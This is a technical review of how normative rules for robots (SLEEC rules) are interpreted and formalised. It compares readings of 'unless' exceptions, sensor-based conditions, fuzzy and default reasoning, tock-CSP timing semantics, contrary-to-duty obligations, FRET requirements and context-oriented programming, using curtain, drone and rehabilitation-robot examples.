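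The wording of these rules doesn't show which reading is appropriate. The second exception about food refines the first, so it should be nested inside the first. The exceptions for physical problems and hypoglycaemia introduce a separate danger, which should count whether or not the earlier conditions hold. Neither reading works well for the whole of rule S2, because it contains both kinds of exception. "Already encouraged" makes sense as a refinement of "too few repetitions", while "physical problem" makes sense by itself.

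### Converting one reading into the other

Either reading can express anything the other can if the author rewrites the conditions and leaves the obligations unchanged. This conversion assumes that both systems check the conditions at the same moment.

If a team means a rule in the last-match sense but its software uses the nested reading, the team can replace each exception's condition Cᵢ with a new condition Dᵢ, which is "Cᵢ or any later condition". Let k be the number of the last exception whose original condition holds, or 0 if there is none. Then Dᵢ holds whenever i is at most k, because it includes Cₖ. It fails whenever i is greater than k, because Cᵢ and all later conditions fail. The nested software therefore selects Oₖ, the same obligation that the last-match reading of the original rule selects.

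In the opposite case, the team means the rule in the nested sense but has last-match software. They replace each Cᵢ with Eᵢ, which is "C₁ and C₂ and ... and Cᵢ". This time let k be the number of conditions, counted from C₁, that hold before one fails. Eᵢ holds if i is at most k, and fails if i is greater than k because it then includes a condition that fails. The last new condition to hold is therefore Eₖ, so the software selects Oₖ, as the nested reading of the original rule requires. If k is 0, no new condition holds and the default applies.

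A rule writer can express York's version of Rule4 in nested software by changing the first exception to "unless a person is nearby or the temperature is above 35". With nobody nearby at 40 degrees, both exceptions then hold and the drone need do nothing. To express the nested version in York's software, the writer changes the second exception to "unless a person is nearby and the temperature is above 35". In the same situation neither exception holds, so the drone must sound the alarm.

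The two readings always give the same result for a converted rule, because each of its conditions can hold only if all the earlier ones do. A team that writes its rules in this form from the start does not need to know which reading the software uses.

The same technique can repair rule S2. Suppose the designers decide that a physical problem should always stop the session, but that earlier encouragement should matter only if the patient has done too few repetitions. They can keep the four obligations and write these conditions for the three exceptions:

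1. The patient did too few repetitions or has a physical problem.
2. The patient did too few repetitions and the robot has already encouraged them, or the patient has a physical problem.
3. The patient has a physical problem.

Under both readings, the robot now sends the patient with the sore knee to the nurse, and it does not ask for input from a patient who has finished their repetitions and feels fine. However, the rule is harder to read aloud to a carer. The mechanical conversions also lengthen rules quickly, since a rule with ten exceptions goes from ten mentions of a condition to fifty-five. York's curly brackets combine the two readings more concisely, but they only help if reviewers know what the brackets mean.

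## From sensor data to the conditions of a rule

Under either reading of "unless", the robot needs to know whether each condition holds. But no sensor outputs "undressed" or "too warm". A camera produces pixels and a thermometer produces a number, so someone has to decide which pixels and numbers satisfy the condition.

### Events and measures

In York's language, a rule set opens with a list of the things its rules can mention, most of them events, which happen, or measures, which the robot can look up. In the drone example from Yaman and colleagues, an event can come from a person (the operator starts the camera), from the hardware (the battery runs low) or from the robot itself (the drone flies home). Measures come in three types, and the rules for York's dressing robot use all of them:

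| Type | Possible values | Condition in a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | True or false | userUnderDressed |
| Numeric | A number | roomTemperature < 19 |
| Scale | Named levels in a fixed order | userDistressed > medium |

The temperature condition belongs to a rule that gives the robot two minutes to dress someone, but only 90 seconds if the room is below 19 °C and 60 seconds if it is below 17 °C.

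York's translation into tock-CSP turns numeric measures into whole numbers, so someone has to decide whether 18.6 °C becomes 18 or 19. The checking software also needs a finite range for each measure, and Yaman and colleagues give 0 to 35 as an example. If a team used that range for the firefighting drone, the software would never check temperatures above 35 °C, so it would never test the exception that depends on such a temperature.

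An "unless" in York's language can test only measures. The rehabilitation robot has an exception for patients it has already encouraged, which depends on a past event. To write that exception, a team would need software that records the encouragement and supplies it as a measure. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* instead distinguishes facts that the robot senses from obligations that follow from them, so the user's request and the user's being dressed are both sensed facts.

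Some measures, such as room temperature, come almost straight from a sensor. Others must be inferred; Yaman and colleagues suggest that a robot could infer a user's distress from a heart-rate monitor, images of their face and their tone of voice. A rule expresses both kinds of measure in the same way.

### Following one temperature reading

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* includes enough code to trace how a thermometer reading leads to an obligation. When a patient is ready to train, the rehabilitation robot greets them and starts the session. If the patient cares about privacy, it also closes the door. If the room is also too warm, it asks permission to keep the door open.

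Say the patient cares about privacy and the thermometer reads 27 °C. The enforcer gets the reading through the robot's own interfaces, and a component called the *condition processor* turns raw data into the terms that the rules use. In the formal model of the rules, the function tooWarm is true at 26 °C or more, so the robot must ask about the door. At 25 °C it would close the door and start the session.

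The published rule and code contain two small mistakes. The comment beside the function reads "Above 26 Celsius", but the code includes 26, so someone who reviewed only the comment would expect the robot to close the door at exactly 26 °C. The printed rule also ends with an exception under which the robot does nothing if it has not asked for permission. Read literally, this exception would stop the robot from ever asking, so the "not" is presumably a mistake.

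The threshold for "too warm" is in the formal model, where a reviewer can find and dispute it. But the software that interprets the camera images determines whether the patient is exercising, and the model receives only a true or false value, so nobody can inspect how that value was reached by reading the rules. The paper's 750 test cases don't cover this step either, because they set the conditions directly and simulated the robot's perception. The enforcer selected the expected obligation every time, but this is no evidence that the robot can tell when someone is exercising.

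### Scopes

A rule's scope can limit it to a place, a time or one of the robot's services. The rehabilitation robot has scopes for the start of training, training itself and mealtime (12:30 to 1:00 pm). Its other rules apply at any time.

In the formal model, a scope is a condition joined to the trigger with "and". For instance, the rule about encouragement begins "if it is training time and the patient is not exercising". Every branch of the nested formula includes this combined condition, so neither the default nor the exceptions apply outside the scope. If a patient first mentions a sore knee over lunch, this rule does not oblige the robot to alert the nurse.

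The boundary of a scope is also a threshold. The model stores the time of day as one value from a list that includes mealtime. If the robot sets this value by the clock, a training session that overruns to 12:35 falls under the mealtime rules, and the training rules no longer apply to it.

### Defining "dressed" and "distressed"

A single cut-off is enough for "too warm", but "dressed" depends on several observations together. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, users score each kind of clothing by how dressed it makes them feel, and set a threshold for the total. In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.8, and a dress scores 1, nightwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a shirt 0.4, and socks or a hat 0.1. A user wearing a shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and so counts as dressed, as does a user wearing only a nightgown, which exactly meets the threshold. A shirt alone is not enough. Only the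 highest score in each category counts, so extra pairs of socks don't raise the total.

Because the user sets the scores, the definition can reflect habits and cultural expectations that the developers don't share. But the result also depends on how the software adds the scores. The paper's formula adds the best score from each category, whereas its algorithm counts equal scores only once. Someone who gives shirts and trousers 0.45 each would reach 0.9 under the formula but only 0.45 under the algorithm. A robot running the algorithm would refuse to open the curtains when this user was wearing both.

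The paper uses age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate to decide whether a user is "highly distressed". It combines them with *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A blood pressure might be "medium" to degree 0.7 and "high" to degree 0.3. A table of rules links combinations of readings to low, medium or high distress, which count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each rule's weight is the lowest degree among its inputs, and the distress score is the weighted average of the rules' distress values. A user who scores above 0.6 counts as highly distressed.

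Physical signs are only a proxy for distress, and the ones used here could easily mislead. For a 40-year-old, the paper treats heart rates from 90 to 153 beats per minute as medium and only those above 180 as fully high. These figures look like exercise limits, because 180 is the usual estimate of a 40-year-old's maximum heart rate, and 90 and 153 are 50% and 85% of it. Someone sitting on their bed with a heart rate of 140 would be rated "medium", although that rate is alarming at rest.

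A proxy can also fail when the robot measures it correctly. The home-care robot that Calinescu and colleagues describe uses the user's assent to an emergency call as a proxy for their autonomy. The measure is false if the user says no, but also if they made no choice because they didn't hear the question or were unconscious. This is why the fall rule later needed another measure for whether the user is responsive. The assent measure may also be true for someone with a cognitive impairment who agrees without understanding the question.

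Assent can go out of date as well. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. Developers therefore have to decide how often to refresh each measure. Otherwise, the robot will treat assent given days ago as current.

### Missing information

York's definition of a measure doesn't allow for missing data, because a measure always has a value. If a towel is hanging over the camera, the software behind userUnderDressed still has to return true or false, and the developers have to choose which.

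Troquard and colleagues' paper contains a version of the curtain rule in which this choice is visible. It is an answer-set program, which consists of facts and if-then rules. The program uses *negation as failure*, meaning that "not dressed" holds whenever the program cannot establish that the user is dressed. It handles "not highly distressed" in the same way. The results are:

| Facts in the program | What the robot must do |
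|---|---|
| Request | Keep the curtains shut and explain |
| Request, user dressed | Open the curtains |
| Request, user highly distressed | Open the curtains |

The first row covers both a calm, undressed user and a calm, dressed user whose robot has a broken camera. The robot would tell the dressed user that the curtains must stay shut because the user is undressed. This is a reasonable way to fail if privacy matters most. The same default works against the user when applied to distress. A robot with no data about distress treats everyone as calm, so it will refuse an undressed user's request to open the curtains however distressed they are.

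The effect of the default also depends on which word the programmer picks. Suppose the program stored the fact "undressed" instead of "dressed". With no information about clothing, "not undressed" would then hold, and the robot would open the curtains. This difference is easy to miss because the two programs give the same results unless the camera fails and the robot doesn't know what the user is wearing.

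The same paper's translation into ordinary logic has no such default. From the request alone, the robot can conclude only that it must either open the curtains or keep them shut and explain, so it can't determine which to do. But if it also knows that the user is highly distressed, it can conclude that it must open the curtains, even without knowing whether the user is dressed.

A team can avoid these hidden defaults by treating "unknown" as a separate case. Answer-set languages also have a stronger negation, which holds only when the program can establish that something is false. In York's language, a team could define clothing as a scale with the levels "undressed", "unclear" and "dressed". Stakeholders could then decide what the robot should do when the level is "unclear", such as asking the user.

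### Readings near a threshold

A true-or-false condition can flip when the world has barely changed. If the temperature stays close to 26 °C, successive readings might be 25.9, 26.1 and 25.9. For the patient who cares about privacy, the rule would require the robot to close the door, then ask for permission to keep it open, then close it again.

Thermostats avoid this problem by using two thresholds. A robot could likewise start to treat a room as too warm at 26 °C and stop only when the temperature falls below 25 °C. This prevents the flickering but changes the rule slightly, since whether a room at 25.5 °C counts as too warm now depends on how warm it was earlier.

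Fuzzy logic does not remove the jump, because the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them shut. With the cut-off at 0.6, it refuses an undressed user with a distress score of 0.59 and opens the curtains for one with a score of 0.61. The cut-off is also questionable. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* justifies it by saying that high distress dominates above 0.6, and gives 0.635 as an example. But medium distress counts as 0.5 and high as 0.8, so if only those two levels contribute, high distress dominates only above 0.65, and at 0.635 the medium rules still have 55% of the weight.

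A degree of truth is different from uncertainty about a reading. A robot might give "dressed" a value of 0.5 because it can clearly see a half-dressed person, or because it has a blurred image of someone who is either fully dressed or naked. Asking the user might help in the second case but not in the first, where there is nothing to find out. The paper deals with the first case and argues that probability is the wrong tool for it. In winter, a user is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but only the sundress makes them dressed. A robot with an unreliable camera still needs a way to represent uncertainty about its readings. Yaman and colleagues listed probabilistic constructs for York's language as future work in their 2023 preprint.

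### Learning norms with uncertainty

An earlier experiment attached uncertainty to the norms themselves. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places at Penn State University, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each one, Pepper guessed what kind of place it was, and a person typed in the right answer. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was allowed to do there, such as walk around or talk quietly.

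Pepper stored each norm with an interval from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. The lower number measures how strongly the evidence supports the norm, and the upper number measures how far the evidence leaves it possible. An interval of [1, 1] means certainly allowed, [0, 0] means certainly not allowed, and [0, 1] means complete ignorance. In the first library, the answer about talking quietly was no, so Pepper recorded [0, 0]. In the second library, the answer was yes, and the interval widened to [0, 0.5].

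The intervals are less informative than they look. A single answer made Pepper completely certain about every library, and after one "no" and one "yes" the interval still favoured "no". The experimenter gave the answers, basing them on earlier research, so they are not evidence of what people in those libraries wanted.

Pepper also recognised only eight of the ten places correctly, and the intervals do not reflect this. It had learned with full certainty that talking quietly is allowed in an office, and it would apply that norm with the same certainty if it mistook a library for an office. Ayub and Wagner left it to future work to use the norms for choosing actions.

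*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes an agent, SocialBot, that learns users' privacy norms from what they say, resolves conflicts when they change their minds, and follows the resulting norms when it shares information with others. The test covered only one kind of action and used a synthetic dataset, and the method cannot weigh the norms of several people against each other. In *NormGym* (2026), AI models move around a simulated grid and receive a penalty when they break a group's unstated norm. They must work out the norm and report their confidence in their current guess.

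Other recent work uses a general-purpose AI model to go from image to action, with no list of measures in between. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such models as the controller of a simulated household robot. In one episode, a man tells the robot that a blue cup contains wine, and a young child later mistakes it for juice and asks for some. To pass, the robot has to move the cup out of the child's reach. It must rely on what the man said, because its camera cannot show that the cup contains wine. The models tended to do worse when they had to carry out a request within safety constraints or household rules.

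Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tried to find out which part of the task is hard. They gave three models 550 simulated everyday tasks, each of which a robot could complete with or without breaking an unstated norm, for example by using a crosswalk or cutting across the road. With no hint about norms, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of cases but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Telling them the specific rule improved compliance. In a further comparison using only Gemini 3 Pro, a written description of the relevant objects and their positions improved compliance more than a list of general norms from a large database did. The model's main difficulty was therefore noticing which facts in the scene mattered. In a SLEEC rule, the people who choose the measures decide which facts matter.

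## When an obligation begins, changes and ends

The previous sections described how a rule selects an obligation from the facts at one moment. The semantics must also define how long the robot has to act, what counts as fulfilling the obligation, and what happens if the context changes before the robot finishes. Curtains take several seconds to open, for example, and the firefighting drone has a couple of seconds to sound its alarm, and people move around in the meantime.

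### Rules as timed processes

York's semantics represents time with tock-CSP, a version of the process language CSP (communicating sequential processes). A process in this language is a pattern of instantaneous events. Time is measured only by an event called *tock*, which marks the passing of one time unit. Yaman and colleagues set that unit to one second. They chose tock-CSP because it supports both searching a rule set for conflicts and checking a robot design against the rules. In their view, first-order logic or temporal logic would have given immediate support for only one of these tasks.

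A few operators are enough to read the drone's rules:

| Notation | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Skip | Finish immediately |
| Wait(d) | Let exactly d tocks pass, then finish |
| e → P | Wait as long as necessary for event e, then behave as P |
| P ; Q | Behave as P, and as Q once P has finished |
| P □ Q | Behave as P or as Q, depending on which event comes first |
| d ◀ P | Behave as P, but allow at most d tocks before its first event |
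| P △d Q | Behave as P, but switch to Q after d tocks |

The drone's Rule2 requires it to sound an alarm within two seconds if the camera starts while a person is nearby, so that the person knows about the recording before it has gone on for long. Slightly simplified, the translation is:

```
Rule2      = Trigger ; Monitoring ; Rule2
Trigger    = CameraStart → (read personNearby at once;
                            if true then Skip, else Trigger)
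             □ SoundAlarm → Trigger
Monitoring = 2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip)
```

At first the process waits for the camera to start. The drone may sound its alarm before then, but this has no effect on the rule, so an alarm one second before the camera starts does not count as the warning. When the camera starts, the process reads personNearby before the next tock. If nobody is there, it goes back to waiting, and someone who walks up a moment later gets no warning unless the camera starts again. If somebody is there, the obligation begins and the drone has two tocks to sound the alarm. Sounding it fulfils the obligation, and the process goes back to waiting.

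Time is measured only in tocks, so "two seconds" is approximate. If the camera starts just after a tock, the alarm is on time at any point before the third tock that follows, almost three seconds after the start. Yaman and colleagues mention that a tock could represent a millisecond instead of a second, which would make this error negligible.

Rule1 is the same as Rule2 but has no deadline. Its obligation is SoundAlarm → Skip, which lets any amount of time pass. A drone that keeps putting off the alarm therefore never breaks Rule1 by being late.

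Rule3 prohibits the drone from going home for five minutes after the alarm sounds, because its operators may be there and it should not approach them with the alarm on. The obligation becomes Wait(300), which lets 300 tocks pass and then finishes. York's language requires a time limit on every prohibition so that no rule permanently disables one of the robot's abilities. The prohibition in "not GoHome within 5 minutes" covers the whole period, whereas "SoundAlarm within 2 seconds" requires an alarm at some point in the period.

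Taken literally, Wait(300) in Rule3 blocks a second alarm for five minutes as well as the flight home, which the English wording does not suggest. Yaman and colleagues explain, in discussing another pair of rules, that a rule forbids any event it mentions elsewhere but not in the clause that currently applies. Rule3 mentions SoundAlarm only as its trigger, so it forbids another SoundAlarm during the wait. Similarly, Rule2 does not allow a second CameraStart between the start of the camera and the alarm. If the operator switches the camera off and on again in those two seconds, the rule is broken even though the drone did nothing wrong.

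### When a duty fails

The alarm might fail because the loudspeaker is broken, or because another rule forbids a loud noise so close to a person. Yaman and colleagues therefore give a second version, Rule2_a, which ends with "otherwise GoHome". Its obligation is:

(SoundAlarm → Skip) △2 (GoHome → Skip)

If the drone hasn't sounded the alarm after two seconds, the obligation to sound it expires and the obligation to go home replaces it. This fallback has no deadline, so the drone can hover indefinitely before it leaves. A rule writer can add a deadline, exceptions or another "otherwise" to the fallback. However, York's grammar doesn't allow "otherwise" after a prohibition, so the rule writer needs a separate rule for what the drone should do if it has gone home too early.

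Philosophers call a duty that arises when another duty fails a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such duties are surprisingly hard to express in logic. His example was a man who ought to help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he doesn't go. Rule2_a and Rule3 happen to give the drone a set of duties with the same structure:

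1. The drone ought to sound the alarm.
2. It ought to be that if the drone sounds the alarm, it stays away from home.
3. If the drone does not sound the alarm, it ought to go home.
4. The drone does not sound the alarm.

These statements seem compatible, and none seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic, which adds an operator for "it ought to be that" to ordinary logic, cannot represent them as both compatible and independent. Statements 1 and 2 imply that the drone ought to stay away from home, while 3 and 4 imply that it ought to go home. The logic does not allow contradictory duties, so the set is inconsistent.

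Moving the "ought" in either rule does not help, because the rule then adds nothing to the other statements, though it clearly should. If statement 2 becomes "if the drone sounds the alarm, it ought to stay away", it follows trivially from statement 4, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. If statement 3 becomes "it ought to be that if the drone does not sound the alarm, it goes home", it follows just as trivially from statement 1.

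This is a large part of the case for special deontic logics. Many of them take conditional duty as basic and define it by ranking situations. In the best situations overall, the drone sounds the alarm and stays away. In the best situations without an alarm, it goes home. "Given no alarm, the drone ought to go home" concerns only situations without an alarm, so it doesn't contradict the duty to stay away after an alarm.

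York's processes avoid the puzzle without any such logic. They contain no "ought" operator from which to derive further duties, and Rule3 takes effect only after an alarm has sounded. In Rule2_a, the second duty begins only after the first has expired.

The disadvantage is that failing to sound the alarm does not count as a violation. Yaman and colleagues explain the fallback as applying if the alarm *cannot* sound, but in the process it applies whenever the alarm does not sound. A drone with a working loudspeaker that stays silent for two seconds and then flies home has complied fully with Rule2_a. This makes the fallback look as good as sounding the alarm, which is probably not what the people who wrote the rule wanted.

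One remedy is to represent what the robot ought to do separately from what it does. In *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, Mirani uses a database-style logic language to infer the current obligations from the facts. A monitor then compares these obligations with the robot's observed actions and reports a violation whenever an obligation has no matching action. Such a report could trigger a fallback rule.

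A timeout also doesn't help when both duties apply at the same moment. For example, a robot might be forbidden to film in the bathroom but required to blur the picture if it does. No deadline exists after which the duty to blur replaces the ban, because the ban still applies to every second of film. If a team encodes the ban in ordinary logic as "the robot is not filming" and then adds the fact that it is filming, the two statements contradict each other, and any conclusion follows. Unlike the drone's rules, this kind of rule needs a special deontic logic, or at least Mirani's separation of duties from actions.

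### Checking the context once or continuously

In York's semantics, the process for a rule reads the measures in the rule's exceptions once, immediately after the trigger. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) also evaluates the condition of an obligation at a single time point, and counts the obligation as fulfilled if the condition is false then. York's process takes a later reading only if the fallback after "otherwise" has its own exceptions, in which case it reads their measures when the fallback begins.

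Other systems keep checking, such as the enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, which evaluates its rules while the robot is running and adapts to changes in context. FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements for safety-critical systems, lets the writer choose when a condition triggers a requirement. In FRETish, its restricted form of English, "upon" triggers the requirement when the condition becomes true, and "whenever" triggers it at every time point when the condition is true. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) added "whenever" in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*.

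*FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) shows how easily people confuse a condition that starts an obligation with one that must keep holding for the obligation to continue. In its example, an autopilot is supposed to maintain altitude whenever the pilot has selected "altitude hold". The first attempt in FRETish is "if altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude". But "if" is a synonym of "upon", and "always" means from then on, so the plane would have to stay at that altitude even after the pilot had switched the function off. The corrected version moves the condition inside "always", so the obligation ends when the selection does.

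The curtain rule is a harder test. Suppose the user is dressed and asks the robot to open the curtains, then starts undressing when they are half open.

In York's semantics, the robot checks the user's clothing just after the request and has to open the curtains. Events are instantaneous, so someone must decide whether OpenCurtains marks the start or end of the movement. If it marks the start, the robot has already fulfilled its obligation when the user undresses partway through, and the rule requires nothing more. If it marks the end, the obligation is still in force, and the robot must finish opening the curtains in front of an undressed user. Either way, the curtains probably end up open. To prevent this, the team would need another rule, triggered by the user undressing, that makes the robot stop and close them.

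Whether continuous evaluation helps depends on how long a request lasts. If the request is true only at the moment the user speaks, the trigger is false by the time the user undresses, and checking the rule again has no effect. If the request instead lasts until the curtains are fully open, the first exception becomes active when the user undresses with the curtains halfway open. The robot then has to keep the curtains shut and explain why, but they are already partly open, and the rule doesn't specify whether to stop the motor and leave a gap or reverse it. If the obligation to explain applies at every time point, the robot must also keep repeating its explanation. And if the user gets dressed ten minutes later, the curtains start to open again, although the user may have forgotten asking.

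Both designs also handle a second request awkwardly. In York's version, the process cannot accept another request until the robot has dealt with the first. The continuous version treats the request as an ongoing state, so asking again changes nothing, even if the user is now undressed and is repeating the request because they want the curtains open anyway.

Checking a rule's conditions only once at least makes the robot predictable, and a temperature hovering around a threshold cannot change its decision halfway through an action. This seems acceptable for a brief action such as an alarm. For a movement that takes several seconds and can expose someone, the team needs to specify separately when the robot should stop, whether it should undo what it has done, and when a request expires.

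### SLEEC rules in NASA's FRET

*SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) extends FRET so that people can write SLEEC rules alongside ordinary engineering requirements. A rule can start with a scope, and each of its obligations can have its own timing. According to Mirani and colleagues, the existing tools for SLEEC rules supported only one kind of timing, "within".

The scopes, which refer to a mode such as training, are "in", "notIn", "before", "after", "onlyIn", "onlyBefore" and "onlyAfter". An "only" scope forbids the response outside the period but does not require it inside. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) describes "after" as starting after the last point at which the mode holds, but in its formal definition "after" starts when the mode first ends. For a robot with two training sessions a day, a rule for "after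 training" would therefore also apply during the second session.

There are ten timings:

| Timing | What the robot must do once the condition triggers the obligation |
|---|---|
| immediately, next | Satisfy the response at the same time point, or at the next one |
| eventually | Satisfy it at some point from then on |
| within 5 minutes | Satisfy it at least once in that time |
| for 5 minutes | Satisfy it throughout that time |
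| after 5 minutes | Refrain for that time, then satisfy it at the next time point |
| always, never | Satisfy it from then on, or refrain from then on |
| until X, before X | Keep satisfying it until X happens, or satisfy it before X happens |

York's language has no direct equivalent of "after", but *Runtime Enforcement* has one and uses it in the rehabilitation robot's rule to show the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule's wording leaves unclear whether the robot should still show the next exercise if the patient resumes the previous one during that minute.

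The software translates a rule with n exceptions into n + 1 FRETish requirements, one for each clause, and FRET turns these into *linear temporal logic* (LTL). This is ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G ("at every time point from now on") and F ("now or at some later time point"). Mirani's earlier paper has a version of the curtain rule about a window. With the timing "immediately" and no scope, it becomes three formulas, all of which must be true:

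- G((asks ∧ ¬undressed) → open)
- G((asks ∧ undressed ∧ ¬distressed) → (¬open ∧ explain))
- G((asks ∧ undressed ∧ distressed) → open)

This is the nested reading from *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. Mirani's earlier paper shows both ways of bracketing "unless" and says it uses the one that gives the last-match reading, but its formula also gives the nested reading.

If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually", and the first formula becomes G((asks ∧ ¬undressed) → F open). The robot may then wait an hour before opening the window. If the user is undressed by then and has not asked again, the second formula doesn't apply, so the robot can expose them without breaking the rule. "Whenever" creates an obligation each time its condition holds, but it does not cancel a pending obligation when the condition stops holding.

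Mirani and colleagues do not specify the timing in their own, shorter window example, but they seem to mean "immediately", because they report that the rule clashes with a ban on opening the window in freezing weather. If both requirements used "eventually", a robot that keeps running could satisfy them by having the window open at one time and shut at another.

"Whenever" can also make a rule too strict. For example, someone could rewrite the drone's Rule2 as "whenever camera_on & person_nearby the drone shall within 2 seconds satisfy alarm". If the camera then runs for a minute next to a firefighter, every time point in that minute starts a new two-second deadline, so the drone has to sound the alarm again every few seconds. York's version requires only one alarm because its trigger is the moment the camera starts.

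A rule writer can use a scope to withdraw a pending obligation. Conrad and colleagues gave FRETish an exact semantics and used a theorem prover to show that the temporal formulas FRET generated matched it. Under their definition, a "within" obligation lapses if the scope ends before the deadline. For example, a rule might require the window to be opened within ten seconds of a request, with the scope limited to times when the user is dressed. If the user undressed after four seconds, the obligation would lapse. SLEECinFRET applies one scope to a whole rule, including its exceptions, so the writer would have to split the rule to use this method.

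Under the same definition, "eventually" can be stricter than a fixed deadline near the end of a scope, even though it sounds more relaxed. Suppose a rule that applies only during training requires the robot to alert the nurse within five minutes of a patient reporting pain. If the patient reports pain three minutes before training ends, the robot can stay silent because the session ends before the deadline. If the rule used "eventually" instead, the robot would have to alert the nurse before the session ended.

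A robot may be able to meet a deadline only most of the time. Mavridou and colleagues let the writer add a probability, such as "with probability > 0.99", directly before the timing, so that it applies only to the response. If it applied to the whole rule, a robot whose trigger occurs in one run out of a thousand could satisfy a 99% requirement while failing to respond every time the trigger occurred. The rule format in SLEECinFRET doesn't include a probability.

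SLEECinFRET also does not yet support "otherwise", which Mirani and colleagues equate with contrary-to-duty obligations. FRETish can express whether something has occurred in the last few time points, so a writer could probably add a separate requirement that the drone fly home if it fails to sound the alarm. A drone that failed to sound the alarm but flew home would then meet the new requirement and break the original one, so the failure would remain visible. But a tool that accepts only drones that meet every requirement would reject one with a broken loudspeaker, whatever it did next.

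## Choosing among programmed behaviours by context

Once a team has settled what the curtain rule means, a developer has to write the code that makes the robot open the curtains or refuse. The obvious way is a chain of if-statements in the robot's curtain program. Casadei and colleagues propose an alternative called CO-SLEEC ("context-oriented SLEEC"). The developer writes a separate piece of code for each clause of a rule, and other software switches between the pieces as the context changes. The idea comes from *context-oriented programming*, which researchers developed in the 2000s for software such as web applications and mobile apps.

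### Methods with layers

A *method* is a named piece of code that other parts of a program can call. In an object-oriented language, the code that runs depends on the name and on the object that receives the call, so "draw" can produce a circle for one object and a square for another. In *Context-oriented Programming*, Hirschfeld, Costanza and Nierstrasz (2008) let the context of the call also affect which code runs. They define context as any information the program can access, such as the time of day, the battery level or a temperature reading. They argue that without support from the language, programmers often scatter checks on such information across several parts of a program.

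The programmer writes a base version of a method and one or more variants, and puts the variants into *layers*, which can be turned on or off while the program runs. If every layer is off, a call runs the base version. Salvaneschi, Ghezzi and Pradella's review *Context-oriented programming* gives the example of a storage program whose base method fetches an item from disk. A caching layer contains a variant that looks in a faster store first, and a logging layer contains one that records the request. A variant can replace the base version completely or use the command *proceed* to run the next version in line. When both layers are on, the variant in the layer activated last runs first. If that is the logging layer, the call logs the request, looks in the cache, and goes to the disk only if the item isn't there.

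In the earliest languages of this kind, the programmer turned on a layer for a particular block of code, and it went off when the block ended. This works if the context changes at a known point in the program, but a user can undress at any time. Von Löwis, Denker and Nierstrasz (2007), in *Context-Oriented Programming*, point out that programmers would then have to repeat the same check in many places, and the checks might take up more room than the behaviour they control. Their Python framework, PyContext, therefore offers *implicit activation*, in which each layer has its own test and the framework runs the tests before every call to a method that has variants. The programmer writes the condition once, and the layer stays on for as long as the condition is true (*The Declarative Nature of Implicit Layer Activation*, 2017).

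*A Study of Context-Oriented Programming for Applying to Robot Development* (2015) proposed using context-oriented programming for robots that provide several services depending on their surroundings, partly because such robots may need additional services after they go on sale.

### From clauses to layers

CO-SLEEC gives each rule one method, and each part of the rule becomes part of the program:

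| Part of the rule | Part of the program | In the curtain rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Event that causes a method call | The user asks for open curtains |
| Default obligation | Base version of the method | Open the curtains |
| Exception clause | Layer | One layer for each "unless" |
| Condition of the exception | Test on the current context | Is the user undressed? |
| Obligation of the exception | The layer's version of the method | Refuse and explain why |

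In pseudocode, the curtain rule could look like this:

```
when the context changes:
    active = 0                        # 0 is the base version
    for i = 1, 2:                     # the exceptions, in order
        if condition[i] is false: leave the loop
        active = i

when the user asks for open curtains:
    call respond()

respond(), base version:  open curtains
respond(), layer 1:       refuse; explain why
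respond(), layer 2:       warn user; open curtains
```

The loop follows the nested reading, as Casadei and colleagues' formula does. It does not mention the trigger, so the robot changes layers whether or not anyone has asked for anything. Here is how a morning with the robot might go:

| What happens | Undressed? | Highly distressed? | Layer | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is dressed and calm | no | no | none | Nothing |
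| The user undresses | yes | no | 1 | Nothing |
| The user asks for open curtains | yes | no | 1 | Refuses and explains why |
| The refusal upsets the user badly | yes | yes | 2 | Nothing |
| The user asks again | yes | yes | 2 | Warns the user and opens the curtains |

The fourth row is a problem because the second exception exists for cases where a refusal might leave the user highly distressed, but under CO-SLEEC that distress only changes which version of the method runs the next time it is called. The curtains stay shut until the highly distressed user repeats the request. To avoid this, a developer would have to store the refused request and call the method again when the second layer becomes active.

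The mapping also treats every trigger as an event. The rehabilitation robot's rule about encouragement starts "when the patient is not exercising", which describes a state, so someone first has to choose between one method call and repeated calls, as with "upon" and "whenever" in FRET. The form of rule that Casadei and colleagues define does not include deadlines either, so a developer would have to program "within ten minutes" inside the method.

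CO-SLEEC uses layers more narrowly than context-oriented programming usually does. It first works out which clause of a rule is active, then turns on at most one layer for that rule. A more conventional design would have one layer for "undressed" and another for "distressed", each on whenever its condition holds. If a user were both, the layer activated last would run first, so the robot would open the curtains for a user who undressed and then became distressed, but refuse if the distress came first. If the programmer instead always gave "distressed" priority, the result would be the last-match reading, which CO-SLEEC also avoids.

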